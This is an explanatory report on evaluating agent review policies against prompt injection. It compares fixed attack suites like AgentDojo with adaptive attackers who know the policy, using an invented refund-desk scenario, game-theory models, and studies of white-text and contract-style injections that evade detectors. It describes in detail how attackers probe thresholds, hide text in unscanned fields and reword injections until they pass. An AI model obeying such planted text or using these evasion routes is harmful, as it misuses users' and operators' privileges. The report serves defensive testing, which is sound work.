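# Adaptive prompt-injection attacks against a known review policy, and how they differ from fixed attack suites

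## Prompt injection, review policies and the two ways of testing them

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that a language model will read during a task, such as an email, a web page or a database entry, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search function, a mailbox or a payment system. An agent that follows planted instructions can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because it can take actions such as sending money.

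Operators of agents add a review policy to defend against prompt injection. The policy is a rule that decides which inputs or proposed actions get checked, who or what checks them, and what happens afterwards. It can be tested with a fixed suite, which runs the same prepared attacks against every policy, or with an adaptive attacker, who knows the policy and changes the attacks until one gets through or the attempts run out. The fixed suite usually gives a lower attack success rate for the same policy, and the difference can be large.

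### Why a model takes text for orders

An agent reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this cycle until it has finished. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, before each step the software combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and every tool result so far into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Only special markers show where one speaker stops and another starts, and the model processes the body of a stranger's email in the same way as the user's request.

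Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which set the command before any outside data arrives, so the data can't be run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may have no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal category of "instruction" to protect. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to grammar, because a parser can separate code from data in SQL but not instructions from data in ordinary language.

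Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models tell instructions from data. They took a task, such as judging the sentiment of a paragraph, and a short unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called. They placed the question once among the instructions and once inside the paragraph. A model that separates the two answers "murder" in the first case and only judges sentiment in the second. The score is the share of questions that a model leaves unanswered in the data, counting only those it answers when they are among its instructions. On a set of 9,160 such items, no model they tested scored high, and neither better prompts nor extra training helped much without making the models less useful. The results show that models can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker, but they don't measure how often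 attacks succeed, because the questions were harmless and the models are now old.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why the markers do so little. It used probes to read from a model's internal activity which speaker the model had assigned to a passage, and found that the passage's style outweighed its label. When text in a tool result sounded like a user, the model represented it internally as it represents real user text. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would work. If style matters this much, an attacker can tune the wording, and any finite list of wordings covers only a small part of what is possible.

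A model doesn't obey every planted sentence, and training and clearer marking of outside text both make it less likely to. But neither guarantees that it won't. David C recommends that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged party can manipulate into misusing its privileges, and use ordinary code around it to limit what it can do.

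### A refund, from message to payment

In an invented example, a support worker at a kitchen equipment shop asks an agent each morning to clear the open refund tickets. In one ticket, a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken and attaches a PDF receipt.

The agent opens the ticket and the receipt, and the text of both enters its context. It then looks up the order record, which holds the price, the delivery date, the card used to pay, and a free-text delivery note the customer typed at checkout. The agent compares all this with the shop's refund rules and proposes a call to the payment tool that would refund $40 for this order to the original card. The payment system carries out the call and sends the money.

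Now suppose the customer wants $400 in a different account. He cannot change the agent's instructions or the payment system, but he can write in the message, the receipt and the delivery note, all of which the agent will read. In any of them, he can put a passage that sounds like a notice from the shop about a corrected amount and a new account. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, the proposed call changes to send $400 to the new account. The payment system's own checks would not stop the call, because the agent holds valid credentials and the call is well formed.

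### The five parts of a review policy

The shop's review policy is whatever stands between that proposed call and the money. Any such policy has to settle five things, and the shop might settle them like this:

1. What it looks at: the text of tickets and attachments on the way in, and refund calls on the way out. It does not look at notes already stored in order records.
2. What triggers a check: any refund above $50, and any refund to an account other than the original card.
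3. Who or what checks: a few lines of code for the account, a supervisor for the amount.
4. How many checks it can afford: code checks every call, while the supervisor has time for thirty cases a day.
5. What follows a flag: the payment waits for the supervisor. If she refuses it, the customer gets a standard email.

The gap in the first item is deliberate, because real policies have it too. Stored text is easy to overlook because it looks like the operator's own. *Bad Memory* (2026), a paper on agents that keep notes between sessions, compares an injection in such notes to a malicious script saved on a website, which runs every time someone loads the page. A policy that scans only what is new in each session will not detect it.

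The trigger for human review can change during a session. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) rate each tool's severity on a scale up to 10 and send any call rated 8 or more to a person. The threshold drops to 3 once the session is tainted, meaning the agent has read untrusted content. At the shop, the agent's whole job is reading customers' text, so nearly every session would be tainted and the lower threshold would in effect be the only one.

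The choice of checker matters most for testing, because each kind fails differently. A classifier is a small model trained to make a single judgement. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested one that scans every tool result for signs of injection and stops the agent when it finds any. It raised so many false alarms that the agent finished far fewer of its legitimate tasks. A model reviewer is a full language model that judges a proposed action against written criteria. Anthropic uses one in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, in place of the human who would otherwise approve each step. Auto mode also uses a separate probe that scans incoming text and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

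A deterministic monitor is code that allows or blocks each action by fixed rules. Text in a ticket cannot persuade it to ignore those rules, but the rules can have gaps. Aljumaily and colleagues built four monitors of increasing strictness and tested each in isolation against 33 working attack variants. A bare list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. The strictest monitor, which grants permissions only for the task at hand and restricts where confidential data may go, let 1 through. At the shop, this kind of monitor would permit a refund for this order, to this card, up to the price paid. It would still allow a refund based on a false story about a broken kettle, because the refund call breaks no rule.

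The fourth kind of checker is a human approver. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a set-up with one on a live machine with real mail and chat accounts. A gate allows each proposed tool call, blocks it, or marks it for review, which pauses the agent until a person decides. Sending a case to a person in this way is called escalation.

Human reviewers get tired, so the number of checks is also part of the policy. Aljumaily and colleagues propose an approval budget, under which the system automatically denies any escalations beyond a set number in one episode. The shop's list doesn't specify what happens to the thirty-first case of the day, and that information would be useful to an attacker.

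Policies differ just as much in what happens after a flag. In *AgentDojo*, a flag from the classifier ends the run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), an agent blocked in auto mode usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent carries on after a block, an injection gets more chances in the same session, so a test of the policy has to continue past the first flag.

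### AgentDojo as a fixed suite

The best-known suite for this kind of test is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace comes with user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. In the bank, one user task is to pay a bill in a text file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, so the office's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks make 240 security test cases. The four workplaces together have 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

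For each case, the suite puts the attack text at marked places in the simulated data that the agent will come across while doing the user's task. After the agent runs, a short program compares the state of the workplace before and after the run to check whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got his transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a language-model judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

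The attack text is the fixed part. The main attack in *AgentDojo* is a template message that tells the agent it must do another task before the original one, with the attacker's goal filled in. *AgentDojo* describes the benchmark as "not a static test suite", and it was built so that others could add new attacks. It becomes a fixed suite when a tester runs only the attacks that come with it. This is easy to do with Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a port of the benchmark that supplies that one attack as its default and leaves any others to the user.

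Used this way, the suite is good for comparing candidates, because each one faces the same cases and success checks. If the shop swaps one classifier for another and six cases flip from blocked to paid, it can replay those six to find out why. A run needs no skilled attacker, so it is practical to repeat the suite after every change to a prompt, tool or model to catch regressions, which are old failures that a change has brought back. The suite also separates weak models from stronger ones. On AgentDojo's public leaderboard, the default attack succeeded in 47.69% of cases against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and in 7.31% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

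Such comparisons hold only if everything else stays the same. When Inspect Evals ran the same two models with the same attack on its own port, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed close to its old figure, at 8.5%, but GPT-4o fell to 31.4%. The port handles tool calls with its own code. The tasks have also changed over time. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a version from the US AI Safety Institute, repaired some tasks, dropped others and added attacks that try to steal data in bulk. The office workplace in the port now has 14 injection tasks, up from 6 in the original paper. A figure "on AgentDojo" therefore means little without a version number. Some cases are also flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the injected text in the bill-paying task can overwrite the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack has no bill to pay.

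### Testing against someone who knows the policy

An adaptive test can keep the tasks and success checks of a fixed suite but replace the prepared wording with a search. The attacker tries an injection, sees how it fared, then uses that result and knowledge of the policy to revise it and try again. Hofer and colleagues ran such a search inside AgentDojo on 80 pairs of tasks, with a language model as the attacker. After each try, the model received a score, the agent's full reply and a list of the tools the agent had called. *SecPO* (2026) used AgentDojo for both kinds of test, running the standard attack on all tasks and adaptive attacks on a subset of 80 pairs. A fixed suite measures whether a policy stops particular texts, while an adaptive test measures whether a determined attacker can find any text that gets past it. The results can differ widely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr,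 Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

The practice of assuming that the attacker knows the policy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers, one of which held that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should need hiding. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Nasr and colleagues adopt the rule so that a test reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of one attacker.

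It is also realistic to assume that an attacker knows the review policy. The shop can keep its passwords secret, but a customer can roughly infer its $50 threshold by requesting a $45 refund one week and a $55 refund the next, and noticing that the second takes a day longer. Some operators publish their rules, as Anthropic did with its limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in a session.

Both kinds of test report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks or targets for which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate depends on whether attacks or targets are counted. *Render Before Reading* (2026) runs seven attack templates against each of 130 task pairs, for 910 trials, and counts a pair as broken if any template works. If exactly one template worked on each pair, the ASR would be 100% per pair and about 14% per trial.

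The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets against one target, and ASR@k is the share of targets the attacker breaks within k tries. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, under an adaptive attack on coding agents, which were 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. At the refund desk, the budget would be the number of tickets one person can open before somebody at the shop becomes suspicious.

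## Stating what the attacker knows, controls and observes

The attempt budget is one line of a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can observe. Testers should write it before they run any attack, because every success rate depends on it. A tester who settles the assumptions after seeing the results can usually find some under which the policy looks good. For the refund desk, the statement might look like this:

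- Goal: receive money that the shop does not owe him, in any account.
- Control: the text of his tickets, the files he attaches and the delivery notes on his own orders. He cannot edit the agent's instructions, other customers' records or the payment system.
- Knowledge: the refund rules, the $50 threshold and the fact that nobody scans stored notes.
- Observation: whether the money arrives, how long it takes and what the reply says.
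- Budget: twenty tickets in a month, from one customer account.

The statement of what the attacker controls determines which attacks count, so it needs the most concrete wording. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, which took 85 recorded agent sessions and accepted a place for the injection only if any outsider could reasonably reach it and it had room for text of any length. The shop's delivery note meets the first condition but fails the second if the checkout form cuts notes off at 200 characters. Gray Swan's rule would then exclude a place that a real customer can use. The shop's tester would do better to keep the note and write the 200-character limit into the threat model.

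*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) lets the attacker put any text into an email, file or database cell that the agent is expected to read, but doesn't let the attacker see the user's request. The attacker therefore has to write something that works whatever the user asked for. This limit matters little at the refund desk, because the worker makes the same request every morning and a customer can guess it.

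### Knowing the policy and seeing the results

People use the word "adaptive" for two different things. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, note that machine-learning researchers use it for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine an attack by trying it on the target again and again. An attacker who knows how the review policy works is defence-aware, and one who revises an injection after seeing how earlier versions fared is iterative. He can be either without the other, which gives four combinations:

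| | Sends one prepared attack | Revises after each result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the policy | Copies a stock injection from the web into a ticket | Starts from the stock injection and rewords it each time it fails |
| Knows the policy | Asks once for $45, through the delivery note that nobody scans | Asks for $45 through the delivery note and rewords the request until the money arrives |

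A fixed suite covers only the top left cell. Labels such as "static" can hide this because researchers define them differently. Shaw calls an attacker "static" if the attacker knows the agent's tools but not its defence, whereas He and colleagues call an attack "static" if it consists of prepared text sent once. Someone who has read the policy and sends one prepared text is therefore adaptive in Shaw's terms and static in theirs. A test report is clearer if it states separately what the attacker knows and what feedback the attacker gets.

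An evaluation should also state whether the attack used what the attacker knew. He et al. assume throughout that the attacker knows the defence, but stock texts written beforehand don't use this knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), such texts worked in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against He et al.'s hardened agents, while attackers who rewrote their injections for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks picked as weak spots.

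An attacker can test and revise his text on a copy of the agent or on the live agent. A customer targeting a shop's refund agent could build a copy from a commercial model and a few mock tools, add his best guess at the shop's policy, and try thousands of wordings without opening a ticket. But the copy may run a different model or lack one of the shop's checks, so a wording that works on it may fail at the shop. Live tries give results that hold for the real agent, but each one uses a ticket and may raise suspicion. A study by He and colleagues separates rehearsal from live attack: developers train an attack generator offline against the agent as it was before hardening, while the iterative attacks query the hardened agent. The attempt budget should count only live tries, and the number of rehearsals should be reported beside it.

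What the attacker sees of each live attempt also matters. Hofer and colleagues gave the attacker detailed feedback, and He and colleagues showed the attacker every step the agent took. An attacker with a record like that can tell whether the agent ignored a text or followed it and was stopped by the supervisor. The customer has to guess which happened from a delay and a standard email. Giving the attacker the full record is defensible if the tester documents it, because it leaves a margin for leaks and insiders.

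### Four chances in a row

An injection reaches its goal only if four things happen. The agent has to open the text during its task, the text has to survive the input checks, the agent has to propose the action that the attacker wants, and that action has to pass review. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps went the attacker's way, so the chance of success is their product:

*P(success) = P(read) × P(survives input checks, if read) × P(agent proposes the action, if the text survives) × P(passes review, if proposed)*

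Suppose a customer hides text in a ticket asking for $400 to be paid into a new account. In this example, with invented figures, the agent opens the passage 90% of the time, the scan lets it through 80% of the time, the agent then proposes the payment 50% of the time, and the supervisor approves 10% of those payments. The attack therefore succeeds 3.6% of the time (90% × 80% × 50% × 10%). A customer who knows the policy uses the delivery note instead and asks for $45 on his own card. The agent reads the note only 60% of the time, but nobody scans it and nobody reviews the payment, so the attack succeeds 30% of the time (60% × 100% × 50% × 100%). It succeeds more often because it avoids the scan and the supervisor's review, not because the model is easier to fool.

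He also gets less money each time the $45 attack succeeds. It brings in $13.50 per ticket on average, compared with $14.40 for the $400 attack, even though it succeeds eight times as often. The $45 attack therefore ranks far higher if the threat model defines the goal as "any undeserved refund", but slightly lower if the goal is a sum of money.

The four chances have to come from the same attack. More forceful wording may make the agent more likely to comply but also make the scan more likely to catch the attack. If a tester takes the highest chance for each step from different attacks and multiplies them, the result may be higher than any single attack can reach.

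Recording each step separately helps show where an attack failed. Shaw audited a benchmark in which 39 of the 43 injected texts never reached the agent, because the software placed a text only if a label matched one of four exact phrases. The benchmark still counted all 43 as attacks. After Shaw repaired it, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, opened the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and followed it in none. Because the model never proposed an injected action, any review policy behind it would have had a perfect score with no attacks to review. Shaw's version also logs every blocked call, which lets a tester distinguish an attack that the reviewer stopped from one that the agent never attempted.

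### The defender commits and the attacker answers

Game theorists call this kind of contest a Stackelberg game. One side, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best response. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used such games to schedule checkpoints and guards. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for AI oversight, where there are also too few reviewers to check everything.

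Let *π* stand for a review policy, *a* for an attack, and *A* for all the attacks that the threat model puts within the attacker's reach. *S(a, π)* is the chance that attack *a* succeeds against policy *π*. The attacker looks for the highest value of *S(a, π)* over all *a* in *A*, and the defender chooses the *π* that makes this highest value as low as possible:

*min over π of [ max over a in A of S(a, π) ]*

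A fixed suite with attacks *a₁* to *aₙ* measures something else, the average *[S(a₁, π) + … + S(aₙ, π)] / n*.

An average can't exceed its largest term. So if the attacker can carry out every attack in the suite, and both tests use the same policy, goals and number of tries, his maximum success rate must be at least as high as the suite's average. This isn't guaranteed if the suite includes attacks he can't carry out. For example, a false rule planted in the shop's own refund instructions might work nine times in ten, but a customer can't edit those instructions. A suite full of such attacks could have a higher average success rate than the best attack a customer can carry out.

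The adaptive figure can also come out lower because the search for attacks was poor. Nobody can try every attack in *A*, so an adaptive test reports the best attack found, which may be weaker than the best in a good suite. Gray Swan's attacking model, Shade, trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns readers to be cautious when comparing scores between models. A low score for a different model may only mean that Shade never learned its weaknesses. A study by He and colleagues found that two published attack generators kept reusing a few tricks in new words. According to Help Net Security, one generator's developers reported that it passed its own check for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A tester can guard against a weak search by starting it from the suite's attacks and keeping the best one found for each target. The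 result then can't fall below the suite's, apart from chance variation between runs.

A policy can also include chance, such as checking one ticket in five at random. The attacker then knows the rate but not which tickets will be checked. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a leader who commits to choosing between two moves with equal probability gets a payoff of 2.5, compared with 1 if both sides move at the same time. In general, the best commitment never leaves the leader worse off than an equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. An operator who has chosen the policy well therefore doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

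Auditors have studied the same problem for longer. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) treats database monitoring as a game in which an auditor can inspect only a few alerts and would-be violators adapt to the auditor's priorities. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises audit games for assuming that the attacker knows the exact set of targets before he strikes. That assumption fails for alerts because nobody can predict the false ones. A customer at the refund desk likewise knows his own ticket but not how many others will compete for the supervisor's thirty reviews that day.

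*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) adds penalties. In its model, illustrated with welfare claims, an audit always exposes a false claim, so the claimant can expect to gain the payment minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. If a false claim for a $400 refund costs the customer $1,000 when the shop catches him, it stops paying off once the chance of review passes 40%. Audits can remove the expected gain only if the penalty is at least as large as the payment. A stranger who sends injections from throwaway email addresses risks almost nothing, so review can stop individual attacks but will hardly discourage him from trying.

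### Five hundred items and a hundred reviews

An invented example shows how a fixed suite can rank two policies in the wrong order. An agent handles 500 items a day, and a simple rule flags 100 of them as risky. Reviewers can check 100 items a day. An attack that nobody reviews works 50% of the time. A review catches 90% of attacks, so a reviewed attack works 5% of the time (10% of 50%).

One policy uses all 100 reviews on the flagged items. The other picks 100 of the 500 items at random, so each has a 20% chance of review. The tester's fixed suite puts 80% of its attacks in flagged items because past attacks turned up there.

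On the suite, the flag-based policy lets through 80% × 5% plus 20% × 50%, which is 14%. Random review lets through 20% × 5% plus 80% × 50%, which is 41%, wherever the attacks are. Now let an attacker who knows the policy choose the item:

| Policy | Success on the fixed suite | Success of an attacker who avoids flagged items |
|---|---|---|
| Review flagged items only | 14% | 50% |
| Review items at random | 41% | 41% |

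On the suite, the flag-based policy looks almost three times as safe as the other policy, but it is the less safe of the two against the informed attacker. It looks safer on the suite because 80% of the suite's attacks are in flagged items. With these figures, it will look safer on any suite that puts more than 20% of its attacks in flagged items, since 20% of items carry a flag. Most suites will do so, because people write test attacks for the places they already worry about.

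If every item is worth the same to the attacker and he can reach all of them, no way of allocating the hundred reviews beats choosing items at random. Giving one group extra reviews leaves fewer for the other, which he then attacks. This result depends on both conditions. If outsiders can write only in flagged items, the flag-based policy is better, holding the attack success rate to 5%. If a successful attack costs $200 in a flagged item and $100 elsewhere, the attacker can expect $82 per attack under random review and $50 under the flag-based policy. Giving 60 reviews to flagged items and 40 to the rest lowers this to $46. The flags are therefore useful, but leaving the other 400 items unreviewed is a mistake.

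The same problem arises in airport security. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) describes an attack on CAPS, a US system that used a secret profile to pick passengers for a thorough search. Passengers could still see whether they had been picked. A terrorist group could therefore send members on harmless flights until it found one whom the system never flagged, then send that person with a weapon. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that airports could search 8% of passengers thoroughly, that a thorough search caught 75% of attackers and that ordinary checks caught 25%. Picking all 8% at random would catch 29% of attackers. Picking 6% by profile and 2% at random would catch 26% once the group had probed enough. In their simulations, four harmless flights without a flag were enough to make the profile worse than random selection. They chose the catch rates arbitrarily and the gap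 is only three points, so the result supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing can deter an attacker. In their example, an attacker expects a 60% chance of a thorough search, which would catch him 85% of the time. The basic check would catch him 20% of the time. He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial flight, he estimates that chance at 41% and attacks. With a trial flight, he learns whether the system flags him for the thorough search. If it does, his chance of success is 15% and he gives up. If it doesn't, his chance is 80% and he attacks. He escapes the flag 40% of the time, so the trial flight lowers his overall chance of success from 41% to 32%.

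The reply depends on how willing the attacker is to give up. A failed injection does him little harm, so he would probably go ahead at 15% as well, and then the trial no longer protects anyone. Unlike the lone passenger, he can also move the text to an unflagged item.

Another of Martonosi and Barnett's points carries over more easily. Improving the basic search helps against every attacker, because everyone goes through it, while a better profile helps only to the extent that the thorough search beats the basic one. In the 500-item example, the informed attacker would still succeed 50% of the time under the flag-based policy even if reviewers were perfect. An input check on every item that cut the success rate of unreviewed attacks to 40% would also cut his to 40%.

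### Whether real attackers know the policy

All of this assumes an attacker who knows the policy, and critics can fairly object that real attackers rarely do. Evidence from the open web supports this objection. In a 2026 report, Google described searching Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for known injection phrases, used the Gemini model to sort the results, and checked the remainder by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. Few of the injections aimed to steal data, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

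*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) independently found a similar pattern. It confirmed about 15,300 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, and 99% told the model to drop its task and do something else. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. If an operator's attackers are like these, a fixed suite of stock phrases represents their attacks well.

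But both searches began with lists of known phrases, so they could not find injections that avoid those phrases. Avoiding them is the first thing a defence-aware attacker would do, so the 99% partly reflects the method of search. Site owners also wrote roughly four-fifths of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, so most did not come from outsiders trying to get past somebody's review. Neither search could cover private mailboxes or support tickets, and an injection written for one shop's refund desk would never appear on a public page.

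There are some signs of more purposeful attackers. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 and expects them to become more numerous and sophisticated. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* relates a story from Adrien Merveille, technical director of the security company Check Point in France, about a company whose agents read its security logs. Attackers used a free-text field in their web requests to tell an agent to stop recording a certain address for ten minutes, and later told it to resume. They must have known or guessed that a model was reading the logs and could stop the recording. The story is second-hand and concerns an unnamed company, so it shows at most that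 such an attack is plausible.

The better reply to the objection is that policies don't stay secret. Google, like Anthropic, publishes parts of its own. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) lists some of Google's fixed defences, including user confirmation, the cleaning of web links and limits on which tools an agent may use one after another. An attacker can learn from this which kinds of check to plan for, but not the thresholds. He can find some thresholds by probing, as the group in *Carnival Booth* does with its harmless flights. Kim and colleagues, writing about audits of training data, accept that no attacker will see an entire auditing strategy, but note that outsiders can often learn parts of it, such as whose work gets checked again. They treat full knowledge as a cautious assumption, since a policy that holds up after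 a partial leak will probably hold up against someone who knows less.

A policy built for an informed attacker isn't always the best one against an uninformed attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the defender need not know which kind is coming if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. A review desk meets this condition if each review covers a single item. The best policy against an attacker who observes it first is then also a best reply, in equilibrium, to one who attacks without observing it. This need not hold if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as can a customer with twenty tickets or anyone who sends the same injection to a thousand mailboxes. In their experiments with such attackers, the result failed in a relatively large number of games.

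A tester who is unsure how much the attacker will know can run the same search twice, once with access to the policy and once without it. If 10% of attacks on the refund desk succeed without the policy and 12% succeed with it, keeping the policy secret adds little protection. If the figures are 10% and 50%, the shop is relying on customers not to find out about the $50 threshold.

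## Testing attacks placed in documents

The customer at the refund desk can write in documents and in record fields. A document is free text that the agent reads as a whole, such as an email, a web page or a contract. The customer's message and PDF receipt are documents, while his delivery note is a record field. This report calls a series of injections in documents a "document-placed campaign", which is not a standard term.

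A document gives the attacker a lot of room. He can vary five things, and each one tests something different about the review policy:

| What the attacker varies | Example at the refund desk | What it tests in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which document | The message or the receipt | Which inputs the policy covers |
| Where in the document | The first line or page nine | Whether the check works on long text |
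| Visible or hidden text | Black or white letters on a white page | Whether the checker sees what the agent sees |
| One document or several | One ticket or forty | How many checks the policy can afford, and whether it connects one step with the next |
| Framing | An order to the agent or a note from the accounts team | What the checker takes for an attack |

A tester should first vary these one at a time to find out which ones the policy is sensitive to, and then let the attacker combine them.

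### White text in a research paper

Some researchers have put instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers, in white text that people don't notice. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Five language models scored each paper from 1 to 10.

For the fixed attack, Zhou and colleagues copied four texts from real manuscripts and put each one at the bottom of the last page. For the refined attack, a language model received the current text and the review it had produced, then wrote a new version. It could do this up to three times, and it practised on a simulated reviewer that normally ran the same model as the real one. The average scores were:

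| Reviewer model | No attack | Best of the four fixed texts | Refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |

The comparison slightly favours the refined attack, because its score is the highest from any round, while a fixed text's score is the average of three reviews. Keeping only the best of several reviews would raise any score. But this can't explain the whole difference. One fixed text left Gemini's average at 6.92, just below its score with no attack, and a single rewrite raised the score to 9.18.

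GPT-5 looks like an exception, because refinement did no better than the best fixed text, a detailed outline of a favourable review. But the search left out that outline and started from two of the other three fixed texts, the better of which scored 5.93.

Which page the text was on hardly mattered. Gemini's average stayed between 8.90 and 8.97 for the first, middle and last pages. How the file is read matters more. In this study, software extracted all the text from each PDF, including the white text, which a reviewer that received the pages as images would not have seen. A policy therefore has a gap if its checker examines the page as displayed while the agent reads the extracted text.

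The result also depended on which model was used to refine the text. Text refined on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's average from 7.06 to 9.78, but text refined on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's only from 5.73 to 5.88.

Zhou and colleagues then added a detector by asking DeepSeek to look for planted instructions before it scored each paper. The detector spotted 99 of 100 attacks, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the score without an attack. Next, they asked a model to write new attack text for each paper to get past the detector. The model had one attempt per paper and no feedback. The detector spotted only 24 of these attacks, and the average score rose to 8.11.

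The effect looks smaller when measured by the number of papers with inflated scores. With the detector in place, the original attack still left 25 papers more than 1.5 points above their clean scores, while 17 others ended up more than 1.5 points below, so the errors partly cancelled out in the average. The adaptive attack left 30 papers more than 1.5 points too high, only five more than the original attack. Evading the detector also seems to have weakened the attack, since only 25 of the 76 texts that got through raised the score by more than 1.5 points.

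A better version of the defence used a separate step to find and delete the planted text before the reviewer scored the paper. With this version, only three papers had inflated scores and none were marked down. But Zhou and colleagues tried the adaptive attack only on the weaker version, so these results come from a fixed suite.

### Clauses that look like drafting

Contracts are harder to screen than research papers because they are full of legitimate commands. The other party also writes much of the text and may want the reviewer to miss something. For example, a supplier might want an AI reviewer to report that a contract contains no service-level commitments, which are measurable promises such as a minimum uptime.

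Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven guards, which are small classifiers that scan text for injections. They used 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones, and planted fourteen different texts in a sample of 60 from each set:

- Nine tell an automated reader what to conclude, leave out or cite. Guards exist to catch this kind of text. Four of the nine look like classic injections, such as a fake system message. The other five look like part of a contract, and one of them imitates a drafting note.
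- Three claim that somebody has already settled the question, for example that lawyers for both sides have approved the terms. They give no instructions, so they fall outside what the guards look for.
- Two are harmless controls. One is an ordinary clause about sending notices, and the other asks AI systems to include the contract's date in every summary.

One guard flagged 92% of the commercial contracts when they contained no attack. Another flagged none of these clean contracts, but it could barely distinguish an attacked contract from its clean version.

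Even obvious attacks were harder to detect in long text. The guard PIGuard detected all four classic injections alone, but flagged only 54% of them inside contracts that it had passed without them. The first version of ProtectAI's guard detected three of the four alone and 2% inside contracts. Most of these guards score about 512 tokens at a time, and the surrounding clauses obscure the planted sentence. Testing a guard on the injection alone therefore overstates how well it detects attacks in documents.

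Attacks in contract style had a different advantage, since most guards didn't recognise them even on their own. None of the seven guards that passed most clean contracts recognised more than two of the five attacks. To find out why, Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences that separated what a sentence asks for from how it sounds. Adding a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions raised the average score of one guard, Prompt Guard 2, from 0.04 to 0.94 without changing the request. Addressing the sentence to an AI system lowered the scores of seven guards, even though such a sentence is more likely to be an attack.

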